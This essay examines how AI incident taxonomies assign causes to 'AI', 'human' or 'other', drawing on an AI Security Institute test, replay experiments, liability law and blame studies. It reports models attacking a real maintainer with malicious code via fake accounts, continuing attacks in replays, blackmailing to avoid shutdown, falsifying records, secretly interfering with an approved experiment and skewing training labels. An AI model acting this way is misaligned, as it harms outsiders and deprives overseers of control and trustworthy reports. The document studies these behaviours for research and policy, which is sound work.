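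But AISI had not designed the runs for this comparison. It used two networks, and mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried a prohibited route in 7 of its 10 runs with flawed instructions. This count is separate from the nine runs above. If Mythos 5 received flawed instructions more often than other models, those instructions could explain part of its higher rate. They can't explain all of its conduct, because AISI also saw such behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

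### Replaying the incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran more controlled versions of both parts of the test. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its earlier messages with a summary. The AISI researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses, so the replays could not affect anyone.

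The researchers first removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers stopped and asked it about the situation instead, it generally said that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. Most of the other models they tested also continued in some cases where, when asked, they said the attack would do harm. An investigator therefore can't establish what a model would do just by asking it.

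An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. Adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack reduced the rate at which Mythos 5 continued from 100% to 12% (3 of 25 replays), though it is worrying that it continued at all. AISI's original instructions had not specifically ruled out using the open internet or deceiving people. The conduct therefore persisted when the model received more facts but became much rarer when it received a prohibition, which people could have supplied.

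The researchers also gave the edited summaries to other models. Across 10 models with 225 replays each, 42% of the replays ended with the model continuing the attack or preparing to. Claude Opus 5.5 never did either. But every model started from a summary of work Mythos 5 had already done, so the replays show whether a model would continue an attack, not whether it would have started one.

A larger experiment addressed this gap with 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and the researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

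| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | In 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It ran out of working memory early in 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | In 24% of runs it stated that tool results were fabricated |
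| Opus 5 | 1% | It mostly held back because the attack was out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Greater awareness of tests may explain part of the improvement |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Greater awareness of tests may explain part of the improvement |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | It mostly held back because of practical obstacles |

The gap between 60% and 0% is strong evidence that the choice of model mattered in these scenarios. But the two models with a rate of 0% avoided attacking for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier, so its rate may not stay at 0%.

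It isn't settled why the newer Claude models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models held back because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. On either explanation, something about the models changed their conduct in these scenarios. But the two explanations predict different behaviour in settings that don't look like a test, which matter most to anyone deploying the models.

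### What supports each label

None of these experiments compared agents with and without internet access, but we don't need an experiment to know that an agent can't contact a stranger without a connection. That access doesn't have to be granted deliberately, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access.

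The filters might have blocked some or all of the attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues ran every model with them off, so their results don't show how much difference the filters would have made.

A coder with all this evidence could still defend any of the three entity labels.

| Entity label | Evidence for it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and five other models did so in none of 44. In the simulated challenges, its rate was 60%, against 0% for Opus 5.5. | AISI's decisions allowed the agent to reach real people. |
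| Human | AISI staff allowed internet access, switched off filters, made mistakes in some instructions and had no monitoring built to watch the runs live. A prohibition sharply reduced attacks in the replays. | Most of the other models did nothing similar with the same access. |
| Other | The attack needed both a model disposed to make it and a connection to the outside. | The label doesn't say what the contributing causes were. |

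AISI's August report listed the agent's persistence alongside the difficulty of the task, the open connection and the missing instructions, without choosing between them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the model's alignment as an additional contributor and says that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

### Training and conduct in a fixed setting

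Retraining a model and testing it again in the same scenario is a cleaner intervention than replacing it with a different product. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up an earlier finding that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in one such test, training on responses that included ethical deliberation reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%. Training on the same responses without the deliberation reduced it only to 15%. The test stayed the same, so the 12-point difference between the two trained versions is evidence that the deliberation mattered.

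A change in a test score may still not carry over to other situations, because a model may learn how to answer that test and little else. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases closely resembling the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits. According to Clauday, training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas improved the score as much as training on 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

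AI models can behave very differently in the same situation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a founder who is closing his company and wants an AI agent to help him hide a $35,000 payment to himself. Out of 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

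Most coders would label this fraud "human" and "intentional" because the founder wants it and asks for it. But changing the model raises the tampering rate from 0% to 100%. The AI therefore counts as a cause under the model-swap test even in a plain case of misuse, so passing the test isn't enough to justify a label that excludes people.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They looked for scenarios in which particular models would fail, and they ran each model only 20 times. The rates also vary by scenario. In another scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an approved experiment on an AI model and could interfere with the experiment. Grok 4.3 made unauthorised changes in only 3 of 20 runs, one of the lowest rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tampered with the founder's records in just 6 runs, interfered in 19 and concealed what it had done in 11 of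 those. A model that simply obeys will do badly when the user is dishonest but well when the danger is an agent overruling its team, so a claim that one model is more dangerous than another is incomplete unless it specifies the setting.

The same researchers also held models fixed and changed one sentence of their instructions. They asked language models to judge 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an order, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals away, but only 3% of the time when told that the opposite label would be penalised. The instruction mattered, but so did the model, since GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label only 11% of the time under the first wording. This also matters for anyone who uses language models to label data, because a model may change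 its labels if it objects to how they will be used.

### Why neither factor has a percentage share

If both the model and its surroundings make a difference, it may not be possible to say how much of the harm is due to each. Suppose a laboratory tests an old and a new model, each with and without internet access, and finds that the agent attacks outsiders only when it runs on the old model and has internet access.

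| | No internet access | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0% | 20% |
| New model | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the old model would prevent all the attacks, and so would cutting the connection. If a factor's share is the harm that removing it would prevent, each factor has a share of 100%, for a total of 200%. If we start instead with the new model and no connection, switching to the old model or adding the connection causes no attacks on its own, which suggests a share of 0% for each. Splitting the harm equally would make the shares add up to 100%, but the split would still be 50–50 if the 20% in the table were 90%, because it comes from the rule for dividing the harm and not from anything about the model or the connection.

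The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two people each lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks to find how much each contributed, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no measurement of bricks and mortar will tell us how much of the wall is due to each person.

Lewontin criticized the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a population among several factors. Its results depend on how common each factor is. Suppose that half of the laboratory's runs use the old model, and that 90% of the runs with each model have internet access. The old model then has an average attack rate of 18%, against 0% for the new one. Runs with access average 10%, against 0% for runs without it. The method attributes 82% of the variation in these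 rates to the model, 9% to internet access and 9% to their combination. If the laboratory instead uses the old model in 90% of its runs and gives half of the runs with each model access, the method attributes 9% to the model and 82% to access, even though the old model is no less dangerous than before and the connection works in the same way.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), compares such cases with forces in physics. When gravity and an electric charge both act on a particle, a physicist can calculate how much each contributes, because each would produce its own acceleration without the other. A model does nothing without surroundings, and an internet connection does nothing unless an agent uses it, so there are no separate contributions to add up. Sober notes that we can sometimes still say which cause made the bigger difference, but only for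 a particular range of alternatives. In the July incident, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5 might have made a large difference, and replacing it with another persistent model a small one. Mythos 5's 60% rate in the simulated challenges does not mean that it was 60% responsible for the incident.

### Is "AI" just short for "developer"?

A critic could accept all of this evidence and still object to naming the AI as the cause, because models get their dispositions from training and developers decide how to train them. On this view, the experiments that retrained Claude showed only that Anthropic's choices make a difference, and "AI" is a misleading abbreviation for "developer".

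The critic is right that the developer is one of the causes, but the model doesn't stop being a cause because the developer made it, and naming one can't replace naming the other. The rates in the simulated challenges were 60% for Mythos 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic developed all three, so naming it doesn't explain the differences. A model also keeps its dispositions when someone else runs it. If another company ran an exact copy of Mythos 5 with the same instructions and access, it should expect the same conduct, whatever Anthropic did in the meantime.

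Developers can also choose a training process without choosing everything that results from it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards finished tasks favoured models that reason their way to convenient conclusions, such as that a real maintainer was part of the exercise. They call their evidence indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, a developer's decision produced this disposition, though nobody decided that the model should attack strangers. The abbreviation is more accurate when a developer deliberately programs a system to deceive its users and it does so, because "AI" then adds little to "developer" except the name of the tool.

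### Where to make a repair and who answers for the harm

The model-swap test shows where a change would help. After the incident, UK AISI planned finer controls on internet access, monitoring that could block actions during a run, and checks that agents could solve each task as intended. Restricting internet access protects outsiders from any model the institute tests, including future ones, but doesn't help a company whose agents need the internet for their work. Retraining the model could help every customer who uses it, though the improvement might not carry over to situations the developer never tested.

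Deciding who is responsible for the harm requires other evidence, such as what people knew and what their duties were. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. This bears directly on AISI's responsibility, and replays with different models would not have revealed it.

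A useful fix may also fall to people who did nothing wrong. Careful human review kept the malicious code out of the open-source project, and a project with weaker checks could protect itself by adding another reviewer. If such a project had accepted an agent's malicious code because it lacked that reviewer, the missing check would have been a cause of the harm, but the project's volunteer maintainers would not be to blame for the attack.

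## Do the labels change what laws, companies and the public attend to?

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to human decisions with training requirements, and risks attributed to AI systems with technical standards. They don't suggest anything for the risks labelled "other", which make up a fifth of the total.

This assumes the best way to reduce a risk is to change whatever caused it, which is often wrong. Nearly half of the risks with the human label involve deliberate misuse after deployment, and user training won't stop a fraudster. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan to limit misuse mainly by technical means. They would train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor use for signs of an attack, restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users and secure the models against theft. A regulator could write any of these into a technical standard,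 even though a coder would label the risk "human".

The suggestion also fails in the other direction. When lawyers file invented precedents, the model's hallucination is one cause, but teaching lawyers to check citations would prevent the harm even if the model never improved. And a technical standard binds the model's developer, who has to test the model, change it or keep it off the market. Slattery and colleagues make a similar point in the same list of recommendations, telling companies that many "AI risks" require human intervention during design, development or governance.

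A regulator could still use the labels as an index. Someone drafting rules for laboratories could start with the 13% of risks that arise before deployment, read the original descriptions, and then work out what change would prevent each harm.

### Where the tracker's labels have appeared

The use by regulators is only proposed, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative names two publications that have used the AI Incident Tracker to report trends, the *World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine. Both sorted incidents by the Repository's seven domains of harm, not by whether a human or an AI caused them.

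The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) reproduces one of the tracker's charts in its *World Disasters Report 2026*, in a chapter on harmful information during crises. The chart shows the number of incidents in each domain from 2016 to 2025. The caption describes it as showing changes in the severity of incidents, but a count doesn't measure severity. In the text before the chart, the IFRC calls for systematic monitoring and draws no conclusion about who or what causes the harm.

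In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported in Time that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. He noted that the tracker behind these figures had not yet been fully validated, and that its makers hoped it would help policymakers spot trends.

The names of domains can suggest causes too. "Malicious actors" implies that people caused the harm, whereas "AI system safety, failures and limitations" suggests that the machine did. Neither name draws attention to a platform that runs scam advertisements or to the company whose software produced them. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that news reports about scams on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta but don't identify the tools the scammers used. In more than a third of incidents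 since 2023, the AI's developer is unknown.

### Which events companies must report

A reporting law could require companies to disclose only what an AI system did by itself, but most of the definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare are broader. The OECD's, for example, covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so it includes the conduct of makers and users as well as the system's own failures.

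Under the EU AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is "serious" if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline depends on the harm, not its cause. It is two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for everything else.

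California's SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They have to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that materialises.
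- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, adopts the same definition. An earlier version of the act instead used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

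The table shows how the wording of each definition applies to four events. An event can fit a definition without anyone having a duty to report it. The OECD's definition isn't a law, and the EU's reporting duty applies to providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Event | OECD incident? | EU serious incident? | Critical safety incident in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
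| Driving software fails to recognise a pedestrian, and she dies | Yes | Yes | No, because the software is not a frontier model |
| A scammer clones a voice and takes a family's savings | Yes | Only if the loss is serious harm to property | No |
| A frontier model in ordinary use hides its actions from its developer's monitoring, without harming anyone | No, though it may be a hazard | No | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
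| An agent in a security test sends malicious code to a real project, and a reviewer rejects it | No, though it may be a hazard | No | No, because it injured nobody and deceived an outsider, not its developer |

The last event resembles the UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026. That incident doesn't fit any of these definitions, even though replays of it provided some of the best evidence that the choice of model can make a difference. The Tempe crash fits two of the definitions, although the NTSB named the human operator's inattention as its probable cause. How well the label "AI" fits an event is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has to report it.

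California's clause on deception is an exception, because it applies only if the model did the deceiving. It would not apply if an employee hid the model's actions from the monitoring team. If a user instructed the model to hide them, the wording quoted by Sidhu and colleagues doesn't settle whether the clause applies, because it refers to what the model does and not to whose goal it serves. Developers would face much the same problem as a coder who has to choose an intent label.

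### Can a company answer that the AI did it?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It could accept that the chatbot gave the wrong answer without excusing the company. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

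A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. They can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others, including the user.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, explain that an AI system can't be a defendant in American tort law, because it isn't a legal person and can't pay compensation. Under a Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, courts will divide the fault in some discrimination cases between the developers and deployers (the organisations that put the system to use) when an automated system has materially influenced an important decision.

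In product liability, naming the AI as the cause can help the victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products released from December 9, 2026. Liability under it is strict, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. If the victim can show that the AI was defective, the claim that the AI caused the harm becomes part of the case against the manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

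### Where blame goes when the AI can't carry it

Jurors may want to blame the AI even though the law doesn't let them. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. Each read two of four scenarios in which AI systems contributed to harms such as lost business data or a fake kidnapping. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault, and the jurors divided the fault again without the AI.

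Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting business data and saw no separate fault in the company that deployed it, which hadn't been directly involved. Another assigned the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Three participants gave the same first answers about a leaked manuscript and then redistributed the AI's 15% differently. The last two columns show what their answers would mean for a $100,000 loss if each defendant pays only for its own share.

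| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Deployer pays | Victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – | – |
| Participant A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Participant B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Participant C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. If the deployer should take over the whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If the share should be spread in proportion to what each party was first allocated, as participant B did, it leaked in only 26 of 95 (27%). Which figure matters depends on who should answer for an AI, and that can't be determined from the experiment. The researchers had no comparison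 group that divided the fault twice without hearing that an AI can't be at fault, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

One proposal is that when a deployer and a user were both careless, the victim should be able to collect the user's share of the damages from the deployer, who usually has more money. This would not help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people assign causation when the law doesn't restrict their choices. In five experiments, British and American participants read about a person and an AI whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses. The AI did the hacking in four experiments, and the other swapped the roles. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed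 total.

In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to do so by hacking. Participants gave the AI an average rating of 80 and the user 42, a medium-to-large effect (0.78 standard deviations of the paired differences). The second experiment, with about 54 people in each group, varied whether the user or the AI chose the hacking. The user averaged 82 and the AI 62 when the user ordered it, compared with 51 for the user and 80 for the AI when the AI chose it. The AI did the hacking in both versions, so its apparent autonomy seems to have made the difference.

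Another experiment, with 160 people, introduced a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. This lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. The user's rating fell significantly in the version where the AI chose the hacking, even though that version also said the user had left the AI unsupervised. A further experiment replaced "the AI" with a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the same version, the user's average rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was presented as one system. Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups for these experiments at different times, so comparisons between experiments are weaker than those within one. They still suggest that listing more causes can make a person seem like less of a cause, even if that person has done nothing different.

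There is less evidence that wording alone shifts blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 American students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous medical advice put several people in hospital. In one version the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the remedy, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. Students rated the AI's responsibility almost equally in the two versions, averaging 49.9 for the first and 49.1 for the second on a scale from 1 to 100.

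Petersen and Almor did find effects with a statistical model that accounted for participants' experience with AI. Participants with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story described it as an agent (p = 0.032). Many ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, which is a good reason not to rely on averages alone. But they also estimated that describing the AI as an agent reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the company, whereas the company's average rating was slightly higher in that version, at 72 against 69. Both versions of the story ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have kept participants' attention on the company however the story described the chatbot.

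How people think about AI may matter more than grammar. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies, two of which used experimental manipulations, in which people who saw a humanlike mind in an AI were more likely to blame it. Nguyen and colleagues found only weak correlations, of 0.12 and 0.11, between how much people faulted the AI and how much agency or feeling they saw in AI systems. But they asked about agency and feeling in the systems participants used every day, not in those in the scenarios.

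### What companies plan for and disclose

DeepMind, for example, uses categories of risk to set priorities in its safety plan. The plan, by Shah and colleagues, covers only significant harms to humanity. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and leaves mistakes and structural risks out of scope.

They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to work as well for AI mistakes as it does for human ones. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit that this is partly because "severe" is a high threshold. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, and because a developer can't create the necessary norms or institutions by itself. They add that methods for aligning models could also help governments regulate them.

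These are sensible reasons for dividing up the work, but the argument about mistakes depends on companies following the safety practices. Uber could have monitored its operators better before the Tempe crash but did so only afterwards. Competition can lead a company to neglect such precautions. Shah and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom on safety", but harm from such a race would often be structural and so outside their plan.

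The plan doesn't show that labels changed DeepMind's priorities. Shah and colleagues designed the categories around the available kinds of mitigation, so their view of what a developer could do about each risk probably shaped the categories.

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose in their financial filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count*, tested whether these disclosures covered the harms that companies' AI systems went on to cause. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and kept the 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed both before and after. A language model sorted the incidents and the relevant passages from the filings into the MIT Repository's 24 subdomains of harm. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of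 100 incidents (kappa = 0.92) and 100 passages (0.89).

For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either beforehand or in its next filing. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the chatbot's type of risk in its filings but not the search changes' type.

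Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or concentrated power. To check whether this gap could be chance, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in the real data.

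They think companies disclose harms that could cost them money. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, but if disinformation damages public debate, there may be no particular person with a claim. This is plausible, though they studied filings and did not measure costs. Their data also leave out private companies such as OpenAI. Overall, the share of incidents whose type of risk went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But disclosure hardly improved for harms to society, where the share has been 96% since the start of 2024.

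The study doesn't test the entity label, because its "system failures" include attacks that people carry out on AI systems. Allmendinger and colleagues themselves applied the Repository's categories to the filings, so the results don't show that any company consulted the Repository when deciding what to disclose.

### Causal stories and the excuses they offer

*Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), by the political scientist Deborah Stone, explains why people fight over what caused a problem. Once an account of the cause is accepted, some people become responsible for stopping or paying for the harm, and others gain the authority to fix it, so groups promote the accounts that suit them. Stone sorts these accounts by whether someone guided the action and whether someone intended its consequences. The examples in the table apply her scheme to a video recommender that makes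 its users watch compulsively.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided action** | Intentional: managers deliberately showed viewers addictive clips | Inadvertent: managers wanted satisfied viewers and neglected the side effects |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical: the recommender automatically carried out a plan to make viewers compulsive | Accidental: the recommender ran out of control |

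A company would probably prefer to call the harm accidental, while its critics would prefer to call it intentional. The label "AI" fits the accidental account well, so it could excuse the recommender's makers. Air Canada's defence and the juror who saw no separate fault in the deploying company suggest that this worry is realistic. But the tribunal rejected the airline's argument, AB 316 rules out a similar one in California, and under strict product liability the label can count against the maker.

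Blaming human misuse can also excuse makers. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation. In most of these, a user or outsider had misused the system, for example to advertise deepfake scams on Facebook. The victims bore the losses, and American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The scammers are guilty, but a record that names only them leaves out whether the platform could have stopped the advertisements. If the human is an operator and not a criminal, the label can make them a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a larger failure.

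Of the labels, "systemic" is the most likely to let everyone avoid responsibility. Stone thought that complex causal explanations were of little use in politics because they don't identify anyone who could take responsibility or any single place to intervene. DeepMind's decision about structural risks is consistent with this, since a developer can reasonably say that it can't solve them alone. A systemic explanation may still be true, and governments can hold someone responsible for part of the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could fine companies for harms to society, which would also give investors a reason to care about those harms.

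None of this research shows that a taxonomy's label changed a policy decision. The blame experiments come closest, but their participants judged invented cases rather than policies, and none saw an entity label from a database. Researchers could test the effect by giving officials the same incident summary with a randomly assigned label ("AI", "human" or a list of every contributing cause) and asking which measures they would fund. Responses to unlabelled summaries would show what officials conclude from the facts alone.

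## How could a taxonomy record causes without naming one culprit?

Officials who see a list of every contributing cause may choose different measures from officials who see only "AI" or "human". There are several ways to design a taxonomy that produces such lists, and they differ in how much they show about the causes, how long they take to apply and how much coders have to guess.

### Several labels, or a score for each

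The smallest change would be to let coders choose more than one entity label. They could then label the Tempe crash both "human", for the operator, and "AI", for the software.

But two labels don't show how the causes are related. "Human" and "AI" together could mean that the harm needed both, as when a lawyer files precedents that a chatbot invented, or that either could cause it alone. The current label "other" has the same problem, since it covers joint causes, alternative causes and unnamed causes.

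The Repository's team could split "other" into four entries: AI and human together, either one alone, something else, and not stated. Only about 300 risks would need recoding, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Analysts could still merge the four entries to compare new counts with old ones. Incidents would take more work. Any joint causes are mostly coded as "AI" or "human", so coders would have to reread nearly a thousand incidents to find them.

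Coders who are allowed to choose several labels may choose too many. People and an AI system are both but-for causes of almost every AI incident, so a coder could defend choosing both the human and AI labels every time. To prevent this, the rules could require coders to name a specific act or omission for each label, such as "the operator was watching television", and to quote the part of the incident report that describes it.

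In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot, language models had to select one category. The Initiative suggests that future models could instead score the relevance of every category. Its example is the seven domains of harm, but entities could be scored the same way. A model might give the Tempe crash 0.9 for "human" and 0.7 for "AI", which would show that the choice was close.

Such scores need a definition. If 0.7 measures how much the AI contributed, it implies a share of the harm, but causes that work only in combination have no separate shares. If it measures the model's confidence that the AI contributed at all, it is useful but doesn't measure the size of the contribution. Counting incidents also requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, Tempe counts as both human and AI, but with 0.8 it counts only as human. The Initiative also warns that language models' ratings can cluster in a narrow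 part of a scale, which would make the counts depend heavily on the cut-off.

### Marking what is known

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) present the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, built for the AI Incident Database. Coders use as many tags as they need to describe what a system was for, how it was built and which technical faults led to the harm. They record their confidence in words rather than numbers, marking each tag "known" if they are nearly certain it applies and "potential" if they are less sure but still think it likely. They also link each tag to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning in a comment.

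Coders recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes for each of the first 41 incidents. A scheme that allowed only one label per incident would have discarded most of them. Coders also marked 51% of all their tags as "potential". Without that mark, about half of the tags would have appeared more certain than they were.

News reports nearly always state what a system was for, but seldom why it failed. If a translation system made a harmful mistake, coders look up earlier incidents with translation systems and draw on experts' knowledge of how such systems usually fail. This is a good way to find likely explanations, but a tag inferred from similar incidents isn't evidence that those incidents share a cause. Analysts who want to know how common a fault is should therefore count the "known" tags separately.

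The scheme covers only technical causes, although Pittaras and McGregor plan to add other perspectives because preventing incidents also depends on how organisations work. It also has no way to mark a cause that investigators have ruled out. Such a mark would stop later coders from copying discredited explanations from old news stories, such as the police chief's early account of the Tempe crash.

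### One label under a fixed rule

A taxonomy could also keep a single label and define it by a rule that leaves coders little choice, as the World Health Organization (WHO) does for deaths. On a death certificate, a doctor lists the chain of conditions that led to the death, from the immediate cause back to whatever started it, and lists other contributing conditions separately. WHO's rules define the "underlying cause" as the disease or injury that started the chain or, when an injury was fatal, the circumstances that produced it. If a man trips on a rug, breaks his hip and dies when a blood clot reaches his lungs, the clot is the immediate cause, but statisticians count the death as a fall.

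WHO selects the fall because preventing the start of the chain would also prevent everything that followed. It doesn't claim that the fall contributed more than the clot. Further rules cover certificates with gaps or with sequences that make no medical sense. Doctors still fill in certificates differently, but coders in different countries who receive the same certificate should select the same cause, so differences between countries' figures are less likely to come from coders' opinions about which condition mattered most.

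Counting only the underlying cause of each death makes statistics comparable, but it understates how many deaths involve diseases such as diabetes. Diabetes contributes to many deaths in which another disease started the chain of events, and doctors list it on American death certificates several times as often as statisticians count it as the underlying cause. The United States therefore also publishes data on all the conditions that doctors list.

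WHO's rule would need changes to work for AI incidents. If coders traced every chain back to its start, they would reach somebody's decision to build or use the system, and the label would always be "human". The rule has to limit how far back coders go. For example, they could begin with the task during which the harm occurred and select the first step that went wrong.

In the earlier example, an agent deletes customers' records before a backup has finished. If the backup tool wrongly reported that it was done, coders would select the tool. If the tool correctly reported that it was still running, they would select the agent. Coders with the same logs should usually agree, so a fixed rule is suitable for tracking trends. But in both cases they would leave out the company's decision to let the agent delete records from the live database, because the company made it before the task began. The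 incident database should therefore also list the other contributors, as a death certificate does.

### Asking separate questions

Coders who disagree about whether to choose "AI" or "human" are often answering different questions. A form could ask these separately:

- Whose act came last before the harm?
- Who could have stopped it?
- Which change would have prevented it?
- Who set the goal that the system was pursuing?
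- Who is legally answerable?

In the Tempe crash, the operator acted last, when she began to steer just before impact. She could have stopped the car earlier, and Uber's managers could have prevented the crash by supervising her better or changing the software. Uber set the goal of the test drive. These answers are compatible, so a coder can record all of them.

Coders should answer the legal question only from a law, a ruling or a settlement, and otherwise write "unknown". A separate legal field would make it harder to confuse responsibility with causation, which the AI Incident Database does in its description of the entity label.

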